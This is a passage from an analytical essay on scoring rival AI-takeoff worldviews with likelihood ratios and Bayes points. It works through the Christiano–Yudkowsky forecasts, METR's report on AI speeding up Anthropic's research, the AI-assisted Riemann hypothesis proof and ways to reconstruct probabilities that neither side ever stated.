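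The formula fails if the worldview affects the event in some other way. For example, gradualists expect heavy investment in AI well before takeoff, and more money might make a gold medal more likely whether or not anyone expects a trick. If this raised the chance of gold from 30% to 40% when the trick exists, the gradualist total would be 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.012 = 0.172. The medal would then favor the gradualists by 0.10 bits, so a modest change to one invented number can reverse the result.

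### What Christiano said he would conclude

Before the result was in, Christiano wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind about larger questions, which is rare. He said it might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Transformative AI usually means AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. The change would move his odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so the implied likelihood ratio is 2, or one bit.

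This bit happens to equal the one he would owe Yudkowsky, but that one compares the two men's forecasts, while this one compares two hypotheses that Christiano himself was weighing. It also concerns timelines (how soon powerful AI arrives) and by itself implies nothing about the shape of takeoff. Transformative AI could arrive in 2035 after a decade of visible economic upheaval or after almost none. A commenter who returned to the post after the market had resolved recalled that people used to conflate slow timelines with smooth takeoff because Christiano seemed to believe in both.

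Christiano answered the question about shape separately. A gold medal might move him from a 30% chance of a hard takeoff, his term there for a fast one, to 50%. The odds go from 3 to 7 up to even, a ratio of 7/3, or 1.22 bits. This supplies the missing second equation:

P(gold | fast) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.3 = 13.3%

P(gold | gradual) = 0.5 × 0.08 / 0.7 = 5.7%

By his own figures, then, a gold medal was slightly stronger evidence for a fast takeoff than for Yudkowsky over him. If no AI won gold, the same figures imply that his probability of a fast takeoff should fall from 30% to 28.3%.

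His reason was that a gold medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and sociological facts than on a slow march of smooth scaling. That is also an auxiliary assumption, but he tied it to takeoff much more closely than the invented numbers above do. His reason is slightly in tension with his view that the bet could not test continuity in crowded fields. The two are consistent if "gradualism" covers several claims and the medal is evidence about only some of them. Someone whose gradualism is only the claim about crowded fields could reasonably have kept the likelihood ratio close to 1.

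There are reasons to treat 1.22 bits as an upper limit. Christiano qualified the figures with "maybe". He also said he would update somewhat less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Moving from 30% to 40%, for instance, would be an update of 0.64 bits. The 2025 winners were also language models from two of the companies investing most heavily in AI, which arguably looks more like the smooth scaling he had contrasted with engineering effort. Even a smaller update would favor a fast takeoff, though, and it would follow from what Christiano, a gradualist, said in advance.

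### Camps with many versions

In statistics, a composite hypothesis covers several more specific hypotheses, each of which gives the evidence its own probability. Its likelihood is the average of those probabilities, weighted by how probable each specific hypothesis was before the evidence. Both takeoff camps' views are composite. The gradualist view, for example, sets no date, so it covers versions with different dates.

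Suppose a third of gradualists expect human-level AI in the 2020s, a third expect it in the 2030s and a third expect it later. The event is that the pace of AI progress at some leading company doubles by the end of 2026. These numbers are again invented.

| Version of the gradualist view | Weight before | Probability of the event | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the 2020s | 33% | 30% | 83% |
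| AI in the 2030s | 33% | 5% | 14% |
| AI later | 33% | 1% | 3% |
| Whole camp | 100% | 12% | 100% |

A rival who gave the event a 24% chance gains a full bit over the camp, although the gradualists who expected AI in the 2020s beat that rival by 0.32 bits. Quoting only those gradualists after the event makes gradualism look more successful than it was. The camp's score must count all its versions, and two thirds of its weight was on versions that gave the event 5% or less. A camp that can accommodate almost any outcome has spread its probability thinly, so it scores poorly whichever outcome occurs.

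In this example, the event is mostly evidence about dates. The early-AI version's share of the camp rises from a third to five sixths. If the discontinuity camp were divided over dates in the same way, its average would also be 12%, and the ratio between the camps would be 1.

Broad labels hide the separate claims that make up a worldview. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" into three claims: (1) within a few years, AI will automate most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress; (2) this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human; and (3) those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive. Someone who holds this perspective accepts all three claims. A skeptic rejects at least one, so there are up to seven skeptical positions.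 Evidence that AI is automating AI research counts against skeptics who doubted that it would, but not against those who doubt only the third claim.

Both camps can also be wrong. When Hanson argued for a gradual takeoff in 2008, he expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and Scott Alexander considers Hanson's position less relevant as a result, though neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had lost an argument about continuity. A scorer can allow for this by reserving some probability for "something else". For example, a scorer might give each camp 49% and reserve 2%, then see an event that had a 2% chance under the first camp's view, 1% under the second's and 50% under some third view. The first camp gains one bit on the second, but their probabilities fall to about 40% and 20%, while the third view rises from 2% to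 about 40%.

### The dispute over METR's report

In November 2026 people who follow AI argued over how much a single report should change their minds, and much of the disagreement was about which claim it was evidence for. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems and their risks, had spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR reviewed internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

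The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment as well as what its conclusions imply.

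The strongest reaction came from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the METR report implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, they now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "top-expert-dominating AI", which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028. The METR report influenced these forecasts more than any other single factor.

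The result was unlikely under their own earlier model. Less than three months before, even its most aggressive version, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 times by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues treated the model as a composite hypothesis. They kept its original range of settings, discarded the simulated futures that did not match METR's figures, and found that the remaining ones had a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is the right procedure if some version of the model is correct. But when the evidence was this unlikely under the model, the model itself may be wrong, and the few remaining futures may match the evidence for the wrong reasons. The group therefore compared the February 2027 date with several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028,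 and looked for errors in the model without reaching firm conclusions.

Tadepalli (2026), who had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, objected in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the report bears on only one step in the argument. In his account, the AI Futures Project's model includes the step from a superhuman AI researcher to top-expert-dominating AI as one more milestone of AI research, so any evidence of faster automation is also evidence that superintelligence is near. But people with long timelines usually dispute that step, because they think it will depend on things that automated researchers cannot easily speed up, such as collecting data in fields outside AI. METR studied the automation of AI research and not what comes after it, so the report is about as likely if automated research would lead quickly to superintelligence as if it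 would not, which is a likelihood ratio near 1.

He is right about that step, but the report can still change the probability of superintelligence by a given date. Suppose it raises someone's probability of an automated researcher by the end of 2027 from 20% to 60%. If they think superintelligence would then have a 70% chance of following within a year, their probability for the whole sequence rises from 14% to 42%. A skeptic who gives the last step a 10% chance goes from 2% to 6%. Both have tripled their estimates without learning anything about the step they disagree on, and they still differ by a factor of seven. Mowshowitz is like the first reader in assuming that an automated researcher would quickly build something much more capable, although he put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

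Tadepalli also doubted that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, he calculated that allowing for this extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

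On the other side, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that researchers' labor is only one input to progress, so doubling the overall pace would require speeding up their labor by much more than a factor of two, perhaps 4–9 times at first and about 10 times by now. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.) Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Tadepalli replied that even a speed-up of seven times would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. He cited a survey in which the median OpenAI researcher would give up 40% of headcount to use the latest AI instead of an older model, GPT-5.2. He converted this to a speed-up of about 1.3 times. The survey covers a different company and compares new AI with older AI, so it probably understates the total effect,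 and Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher. But with estimates ranging from 1.3 to 12 times, METR's doubling could be either strong or weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

On that question, at least one participant said beforehand what he would conclude. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says in its full title that such a speed-up would radically shorten the writer's timelines, and it defines the speed-up as an effect equal to having employees do everything four times faster. Like Christiano's statement about the Olympiad, this specifies which claim the evidence would support, here a claim about timelines.

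Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took a position between the two readings. He updated strongly toward AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after that automation until it produces superintelligence. An explosion requires a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thought the report showed that the supply of labor was growing much faster than he had believed. He learned less from it about whether labor can substitute for experiments. A doubling without an obvious shortage of compute refutes the most pessimistic views, but the shortage could still come later. He added that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude that research effort yields more progress than they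 thought, since something must have made progress faster.

Davidson's ratio for an explosion is thus somewhat above 1, while Tadepalli's is about 1 for the step to superintelligence. The two are compatible, because Davidson was asking whether computing power will hold back AI research, while the skeptics are mainly concerned about data from outside that research. Gradualists and Yudkowsky disagree about a somewhat different question. Christiano had long argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it, and a doubling of the pace with humans still in charge looks like that intermediate stage. But Yudkowsky had always granted that there would be precursors. Without a probability from each side for an acceleration of this size, the report earns neither view any points.

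Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports two forecasts of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%. If we take Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, he would gain 1.32 bits if the explosion happens, and Erdil would gain 0.68 bits if it does not. But the event would test more than one claim at once. If 2029 arrives without an explosion, we will not be able to tell from Erdil's points whether the feedback loop is too weak or has merely not started yet.

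## Choosing events on which the two views differ

A better event would come well before takeoff, and gradualists and their opponents would give it clearly different probabilities because of their views on takeoff. Yudkowsky and Christiano spent several days in September 2021 looking for such events, with help from Ajeya Cotra and others, and found few.

### Why near-term forecasts agree

Yudkowsky's explanation was that both scenarios start the same way. In his, business continues as usual until the world suddenly begins to end, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it transforms everything. Until the scenarios diverge, both men extend the same trend lines, so the likelihood ratio between their forecasts stays near 1.

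One of Yudkowsky's predictions shows how hard it is to find events on which the two views differ. He predicted that AI would pass through the human range of ability faster and faster, as it had done more quickly in Go than in chess. Christiano was willing to bet on how long AI would take to get from the level of a typical high-school student to that of an Olympiad medalist. But Yudkowsky expected that somebody would collect the past data and find that the times were getting shorter, and that he and Christiano would then both extrapolate the same trend.

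The need for a measurable event makes it harder to find one on which the two views differ. Yudkowsky believed that trends on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) were especially likely to continue, partly because developers work to improve those scores. He expected the jumps to come in things that are harder to measure, such as whether a model seems to understand what it is told. The events that are easiest to bet on are therefore often the ones on which he agreed with gradualists.

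Christiano did not accept that the two views had to agree. He offered to bet on wages, the size of industries, the revenue of AI products, benchmark scores or anything else Yudkowsky chose, and he thought they would differ on almost any number. Yudkowsky answered that he did not think he knew numbers. Christiano found it strange that there should be one deep truth about AI that would surprise people like him, and no similar truths about the rest of the world. He could accept it if there were no disagreements before the end, but he thought Yudkowsky should then not claim credit for his worldview's predictions or treat past events as evidence against the other side.

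The arithmetic supports Christiano here, but it also applies to his own view. If the two views gave the same probability to ten years of steady progress, then seeing that progress is not evidence for gradualism.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that a destination can be easier to predict than the path. People could have used physics to predict that humans would one day send a probe to the Moon, long before anyone could predict when, or what rockets would be able to do five years later. On this account, Yudkowsky claims to know roughly where AI is going but not what will happen each year, while Christiano claims to know something about both. The defender concluded that Christiano should list many specific predictions and Yudkowsky should bet weakly against the whole list, because he expects more surprises. A critic replied that Christiano would then take all the risk, while Yudkowsky judged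 him against a baseline that only Yudkowsky knew.

The defense is a good reason for Yudkowsky to have no bold forecasts for 2024, but it does not excuse him from giving probabilities, which can express his uncertainty. Suppose Christiano gives a 90% chance that a certain measure will stay close to its trend, and Yudkowsky, who thinks trends break more often, gives 70%. If the trend holds, Christiano gains 0.36 bits. If it breaks, Yudkowsky gains 1.58 bits, even if he did not predict the direction. Cotra similarly proposed betting on how many of a basket of benchmarks would break upward within two or three years. Yudkowsky agreed in principle, but he was pessimistic about settling what counted as a break and what the probabilities should be.

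### How much evidence to expect from a question

Before anyone spends time on a question, they can calculate how much it is likely to teach them. The expected evidence is the average number of bits by which a forecaster with the correct probability will lead a rival. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the correct probability is *p* and the rival says *q*, it is

D(*p*‖*q*) = *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]

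The first term is the award if the event happens, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second is the same product for the event not happening. The total is zero if the two views give the event the same probability and positive otherwise.

For the Olympiad bet, the only one Yudkowsky and Christiano settled on, the expected gain is about 0.05 bits if Yudkowsky's 16% was correct and about 0.04 bits if Christiano's 8% was. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to 4.32 bits, so an observer who starts at even odds would need roughly 87 to 106 independent questions like this one to expect 20 to 1 odds in favor of the better forecaster.

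| Pair of probabilities | Expected bits if the first is right | Expected bits if the second is right | Questions needed to expect 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 765–960 |
| 16% and 8% | 0.050 | 0.041 | 87–106 |
| 20% and 5% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 21–32 |
| 90% and 70% | 0.17 | 0.22 | 19–26 |
| 75% and 25% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 5–6 |
| 50% and 5% | 1.20 | 0.71 | 4–6 |

The top two rows have the same ratio if the event happens, but the question in the first row is worth only about a ninth as much because its event almost never happens. A dramatic event that both sides consider very unlikely is therefore usually a poor choice. The best pairs of probabilities are far apart, with at least one near the middle of the range. Yudkowsky thought such pairs would be very hard to find. He did not expect to come up with any event in the next five years that he would put at 75% and Christiano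 at 25%.

The more realistic alternative is a batch of modest disagreements. Christiano gave an example of eight events, each of which he assigned a probability of 4% and Yudkowsky 12%. If none happened, the result would favor Christiano by a factor of 2. If one happened, it would favor Yudkowsky by a factor of about 1.5 by Christiano's estimate, or 1.63 exactly. The expected evidence from all eight is 0.64 bits if Yudkowsky's probability is right and 0.46 bits if Christiano's is. The batch would provide about ten times as much evidence as the Olympiad bet, but it would still change an observer's odds only modestly.

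### One event under several descriptions

These calculations assume that everyone agrees on what the event is, but people in the takeoff debate don't agree on this for the two most disputed pieces of evidence, the language model GPT-3 and the Go program AlphaGo.

OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers often measure such models by how well they predict the next word of a text, and on that measure GPT-3 continued a fairly smooth trend from earlier and smaller models. It could also do new things, such as picking up a task from a few examples in its instructions. A gradualist can therefore correctly describe GPT-3 as another point on a smooth curve, and an opponent can correctly describe it as a sudden set of new abilities.

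Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, attacked the first description. He argued that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its score on a standard collection of text, and that nobody had reason to care about a small improvement in that score before seeing what the model could do. He asked who had predicted in 2018 what a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) would be able to do, and what abilities would appear at ten times that size. He added that trends can stop, since each innovation eventually stops producing improvements and the trend continues only if another innovation arrives in time.

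Yudkowsky used this argument to accuse gradualists of a shell game, in which they respond to a jump in abilities by pointing to an underlying measure that stayed smooth, then tell people to expect the abilities of future AI to arrive smoothly too. He wrote that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, not whether human brain size has stayed on its trend.

Christiano called this "totally bogus". He was willing to forecast the jobs that AI does, the money people pay for it or its score on any benchmark, as well as word prediction, and Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought those were unsuitable. He also thought Gwern had the history slightly wrong. In his view, people who work on these models usually extrapolate performance on tasks they care about, and GPT-3 was surprising mainly because pessimists had expected the trends to break, but the trends continued.

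A commenter offered some early evidence on how abilities follow from the smooth line, describing preliminary results from BIG-bench, a collection of about 200 varied tasks. The average score rose slowly with model size up to about ten billion parameters and then much faster, and scores on some tasks went from near zero to almost human level. Another commenter pointed out that a score with a floor and a ceiling tends to rise fastest in the middle, and that contributors may have preferred tasks that small models fail and large ones can learn. The apparent jump could therefore come partly from the choice of tasks.

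Gwern's point is a strong objection to citing the smooth line as a success for gradualism, because a forecast of word prediction becomes a forecast of abilities only if somebody has stated the connection in advance. But the objection does not earn the discontinuity view any points either, since nobody had used that view to put a probability on those abilities. Christiano's offer is the right remedy, but it is difficult to carry out because, as Yudkowsky admitted, milestones such as "useful without retraining" are much easier to recognize afterwards than to define beforehand.

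With invented numbers, we can see how much the description matters. Assume that the two facts about GPT-3 are independent under each view.

| Description of GPT-3 | Gradualist view | Discontinuity view | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction stays on its trend | 90% | 80% | 0.17 bits to the gradualists |
| A major ability appears that nobody forecast | 30% | 60% | 1 bit to their opponents |
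| Both | 27% | 48% | 0.83 bits to their opponents |

Someone who chooses the description after the event can give the award to either side. The last row is the fairest because it includes both facts, but it is sensitive to the guessed probabilities. If gradualists would have given an unforeseen ability a 50% chance, the award in that row falls to 0.09 bits.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky regarded it as a shock. Christiano compared it with a 2014 graph that showed Go programs improving by about one stone (a fixed step in playing strength) a year. The version that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of about four years earlier, which is roughly on trend. DeepMind's later systems were much further ahead. Christiano first put their lead at five or six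 years of normal progress, then recalculated it as about ten, which he agreed was "just a lot bigger than 5". His description of the same line of research therefore ranged from "slightly early" to "a decade early", depending on which version he measured and how.

The date of the forecast is also part of the description. In 2014 Nick Bostrom wrote that, at the current rate of improvement, Go programs might beat the human champion in about a decade, so a win in 2016 was a large surprise. By the eve of the match with Lee, after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, two public forecasting sites gave it chances of 64% and 65%. Yudkowsky remembered the best forecasters saying 20%, but a commenter looked up the records. Even a rival who was certain that AlphaGo would win could have gained only 0.62 bits over a forecast of 65%. Anyone who treats the match as strong evidence must be using forecasts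 from before the Fan Hui news, and should say who made them.

Christiano had another reason for not counting AlphaGo against his view. He expects smooth progress where many people are already working hard, and few had worked on Go before DeepMind put a large team on it. Cotra drew the same distinction using the Wright brothers' airplane, which was a sudden jump in how high a powered machine could fly but not in the cost of travel per mile. Many people were trying to lower that cost, while almost nobody was trying to make powered machines fly higher. Limiting the theory to crowded fields is reasonable, but it makes it easy to excuse any jump by saying afterwards that the field was not crowded, so gradualists need to list the crowded fields in advance.

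Christiano partly did this when he said that machine translation was already fairly crowded, and that in such fields he would be increasingly surprised if one clever idea helped more than spending four times as much on computing. He then looked at the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. It seemed to show a hundredfold saving in computing for English-to-German translation and a tenfold saving for English-to-French, and he conceded that this was evidence against his view. Yudkowsky suggested that surprising results deserve checking, so somebody reanalyzed the paper's figures. Depending on the calculation, the saving ranged from nothing to more than 300-fold, so the same figures can put the transformer above or below Christiano's fourfold threshold.

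A vague threshold can also make an event useless by making it almost certain. Yudkowsky expected the GPT line of models to need a large design change before it could start to think deeply, whereas Christiano thought bigger models and routine adjustments would probably be enough. To find out what "large" meant, Christiano listed five possible changes, and Yudkowsky rated several of them as large. Christiano noticed that, by that standard, large changes were already happening more than once a year. Both views would then give nearly 100% to another one. Yudkowsky replied that large changes that bring large improvements are much rarer. Such a change is a better event to use, but it needs its own definition.

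### The tests they found

By the end, the two men had a short list of developments that would fit one view better than the other. The list started with fast economic growth on the gradualist side and early theorem proving on Yudkowsky's.

| Proposed test | View it would favor | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | Discontinuity | 2025 | Happened, for one bit between the two men |
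| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before world output grows 7% a year | Discontinuity, according to Yudkowsky | None | Happened |
| World output grows 10% in one year because of AI | Gradualist | None | Has not happened |
| Training a single model costs $10 trillion | Gradualist | None | Has not happened |
| AI spending stays low | Discontinuity, according to Christiano | None | Spending has risen very fast |
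| Income from AI coding tools grows smoothly or in jumps | Gradualist if smooth, discontinuity if jumpy | About 2026 | Could have resolved, but they agreed on no measure of smoothness |
| DeepMind beats Google's other AI lab at translation with a tenth of the computing | Discontinuity | 2022 | Could have resolved, but needed figures that companies rarely publish |

Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed whether an automated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, would come before sustained growth of 7% a year in world output. Christiano tentatively suggested a one-in-three chance and guessed that Yudkowsky was above 90%. If so, a proof before such growth would have earned Yudkowsky at least 1.43 bits. But Yudkowsky explained that he was confident only that the growth would not come before the end of the world. For a proof before the end, he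 gave about 40% if the end was roughly five years away and 65% if it was further off.

A proof made with AI appeared in November 2026, when there had been no sustained 7% growth. Yudkowsky's probability for the proposed test could not have been higher than his probability for a proof before the end, so the ratio to Christiano's one in three is at most 1.95, or just under one bit. If his probability for the test was 40%, the ratio would be 1.2, or 0.26 bits. These probabilities are rough figures from a conversation, and the two never decided how much human help an "automated" proof could have. Christiano also said a few days later that he would not find such a proof very surprising, because he expected 7% growth to come late, leaving plenty of time for a proof first. The proof is evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

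Christiano said that low growth in AI spending would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he himself expected spending to reach absurd levels quite fast, while Yudkowsky's view was compatible with spending staying small. High growth must therefore favor Christiano, since the probabilities of the two outcomes add up to one under each view. How much it favors him is unknown, because neither man said what counted as low growth or how likely it was.

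Yudkowsky estimated that a $10 trillion model might be 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own, unless he was overestimating how strongly Christiano predicted it. That ratio is 4.3 bits of evidence, far more than any other test on the list would give. He also said that an observer should start to lean slightly toward Christiano once spending passed $50 billion. Spending may have passed that threshold by now, but that depends on whether he meant a single model or a whole project, and his wording shifted between the two.

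Yudkowsky complained that tests like this one, or 10% growth, let gradualists win but never lose, because they set no date. A deadline would solve that. Suppose gradualists gave a 40% chance to AI-driven growth of 10% in some year before 2031, and their opponents gave it 10%. These numbers are invented, and the gradualist figure would have to average over people who expect powerful AI at very different times. If the growth came, gradualists would gain 2 bits. If it did not, their opponents would gain 0.58 bits when the deadline passed. The expected evidence is 0.45 bits if the gradualists are right and 0.33 bits if their opponents are, about as much as from eight or nine questions like the Olympiad one.

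### A short test for a proposed event

An event is worth adding to the ledger, the full list of events scored between the two views, if it passes five checks.

1. **Wording.** Write down the measure, the threshold, the deadline and who will judge, all before the outcome. For a claim about smooth progress, also write down whether the field counts as crowded.
2. **Numbers.** Get a probability from each side before it sees the other's. Yudkowsky once found that he could not put Christiano's estimate out of his mind, and after that they hid their numbers from each other until both had answered.
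3. **Expected evidence.** Put the two numbers into the formula, once with each as the correct one. If both results are under a tenth of a bit, more than 43 such questions would be needed to expect odds of 20 to 1, so look for a better question or a large batch.
4. **Source of the gap.** Ask each side why its number is what it is. If the answer is mostly about knowing the field, the event will test that knowledge and say little about takeoff.
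5. **Other descriptions.** Describe the same outcome as an opponent would. If the award changes sides, combine both descriptions into one event and ask for new probabilities.

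## Reconstructing probabilities that a camp never stated

For most events that people cite in the takeoff debate, neither side stated a probability. Anyone who wants to score these events has to reconstruct the probabilities, and some methods are much more trustworthy than others.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) records in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that four separate checks finished the next day without errors. By then, world output had not doubled within any four-year period, which is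 the debate's standard test. The event to score is therefore an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the first such doubling. Neither camp gave this event a probability in 2021.

### Which probability to reconstruct

In *Theory and Evidence* (1980), the philosopher Clark Glymour described what philosophers call the problem of old evidence. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explains a shift in Mercury's orbit, and physicists took this as strong support for the theory, even though astronomers had known about the shift for more than half a century. But someone who is certain of a fact gives it a probability of 1, and must then also give it a probability of 1 under every theory they consider possible. The likelihood ratio between any two of these theories is then 1, so it seems that a known fact can never support a theory.

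The Riemann proof is now old evidence too. If we asked both camps today how probable it is that the proof came before a four-year doubling, each camp's literal answer would be 100%, so neither would gain any points.

One reply is to use the probabilities that people held before they learned the fact. This doesn't help with Mercury, because nobody had thought of general relativity when astronomers discovered the shift in its orbit. It works better for takeoff, since both views are years older than the proof, but only where somebody wrote down a probability.

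The philosopher Colin Howson defended another reply, which is to ask what probability people would give if they knew everything they now know except this fact. But it is hard to decide what else they should forget. Kai Williams notes that OpenAI solved another of the Millennium problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, in September 2026 and released 706 significant results a month later. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge's own timeline of the advances behind his proof begins with an OpenAI announcement of October 6. If we forget only the proof, both camps should have thought a proof fairly likely to come soon, and the ratio would probably be close to 1. If we forget those earlier results as well, we need a rule for how much to forget.

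Daniel Garber proposed a third answer in 1983. He argued that general relativity gained support in 1915 from the discovery that it implied Mercury's perihelion shift. The shift itself was already known, but the fact that the theory implied it was new. This is a good account of physics, where anyone can check the derivation. It is risky for a loosely stated view about AI, because a motivated person who knows the outcome can usually find some argument from the view to that outcome.

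For Bayes points, the most useful question to answer is Howson's with a fixed date: what would a careful holder of the view have said in September 2021, knowing only what was public then? Where records survive, this is the same as the historical question. Even without them, the scorer knows to ignore anything that became public after that date.

### Numbers for a similar event

The best substitute for a missing probability is one that the same person gave, at the time, for a similar event. The substitute fails if the argument connecting the two events is weak, or if the original number depended on a condition that the new event lacks.

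For the Riemann hypothesis, the available numbers are unusually close. Christiano gave a one in three chance of a proof before 7% growth, and Yudkowsky gave a 40–65% chance of a proof before the end of the world. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19% a year, so the economy would almost certainly reach 7% first. Christiano's probability of a proof before the doubling should therefore be at least one in three.

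Yudkowsky expected no four-year doubling before the end. On his view, a proof that comes before the end also comes before any doubling, so his 40–65% carries over almost unchanged.

One adjustment remains, because one in three was Christiano's personal figure and he gave a fast takeoff about a 30% chance. Suppose that he would have agreed with Yudkowsky about what happens before a fast takeoff. If *g* is the probability under a gradual takeoff, then

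0.333 = 0.7 × *g* + 0.3 × 0.40, so *g* = 30%

0.333 = 0.7 × *g* + 0.3 × 0.65, so *g* = 20%

The minimum for the gradualist view then falls from 33% to 20–30%. Christiano never said he agreed with Yudkowsky on this, so the adjustment is less certain than the original 33%.

The Olympiad forecasts are a worse match. Both had a deadline, which our event lacks, and a system can win a contest for high-school students long before it can do research. The 8% and 16% are therefore very weak evidence about whether mathematics or economic growth comes first.

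### Deriving a number from explicit claims

If there is no similar number, the next best source is what the view's holders claimed. Those claims limit the probabilities they could consistently have given the event. The weakness of this method is that opponents tend to add their own steps to the reasoning.

In 2021, Yudkowsky attributed to gradualism a prediction that its supporters had not stated. He had heard that Steve Jobs tried and failed to find a successor with even 90% of his ability, although Apple could have paid almost any salary. Yudkowsky counted this against gradualism, arguing that the view would have predicted plenty of people slightly less able than Jobs, as it predicts plenty of AI projects slightly behind the leading one. Christiano answered that only Yudkowsky saw the two claims as closely related. Christiano's own rule was to expect future progress in a field to resemble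 past progress, which implied nothing about how much people differ in ability. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that ordinary data on income and ability already lead us to expect very few people at the extremes, especially when a job requires several rare qualities.

Yudkowsky was not satisfied, because he suspected that gradualists apply their principle wherever it turns out to work, like someone who claims that a coin always lands heads on special occasions but checks the coin before deciding which occasions were special. That is a fair worry about any view applied after the fact. It gives critics a reason to get the view's holders to accept each step in advance, but it doesn't allow critics to supply the steps for them.

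Christiano's closest remark about mathematics and growth was that Olympiad gold "could be well before massive economic impact". The Riemann hypothesis is much harder than the Olympiad, so AI should prove it later, when there has been more time for economic impact. The probability that the proof comes before the impact can therefore be no higher than the probability that gold does. The remark sets this maximum but doesn't show that Christiano expected the proof to come first, and we can't put a number on the maximum without knowing what he meant by "could".

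The closest Yudkowsky came to stating a probability was his remark, under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, that a four-year doubling before the end of the world was more likely in Christiano's universe than in his own. Such a doubling would therefore favor Christiano's view, but here too we can't tell from the remark by how much.

### Turning words into numbers

Sherman Kent, a senior analyst at the CIA, discovered how differently people read such words. In 1951 his office wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65 percent, but an official who read the estimate told him he had taken it to mean a much lower one. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what probability they had in mind. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

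Psychologists later measured these differences. In *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (1986), Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues showed people pairs of spinners whose colored areas represented probabilities, and asked how much better a given word described one spinner than the other. They used each person's answers to calculate how well each word fitted every probability from 0 to 1 for that person. People differed greatly, but each person was fairly consistent. In a 2014 study across 24 countries, Budescu and other colleagues found that the public read the probability phrases in international climate reports as closer to 50% than the reports intended.

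Recent studies have found much the same. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people for a 2018 article in *Harvard Business Review*, and readings of "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to 80%, as in Kent's office. For *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle and colleagues gave 924 people statements that used the US intelligence agencies' official vocabulary. Without guidance, their readings matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Adding the numerical range in brackets after the phrase raised this only to 66%.

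The probabilities 20% and 80% differ by a factor of four, or two bits. A scorer who can choose any reading in that range can therefore change the score by up to twice the award for the Olympiad.

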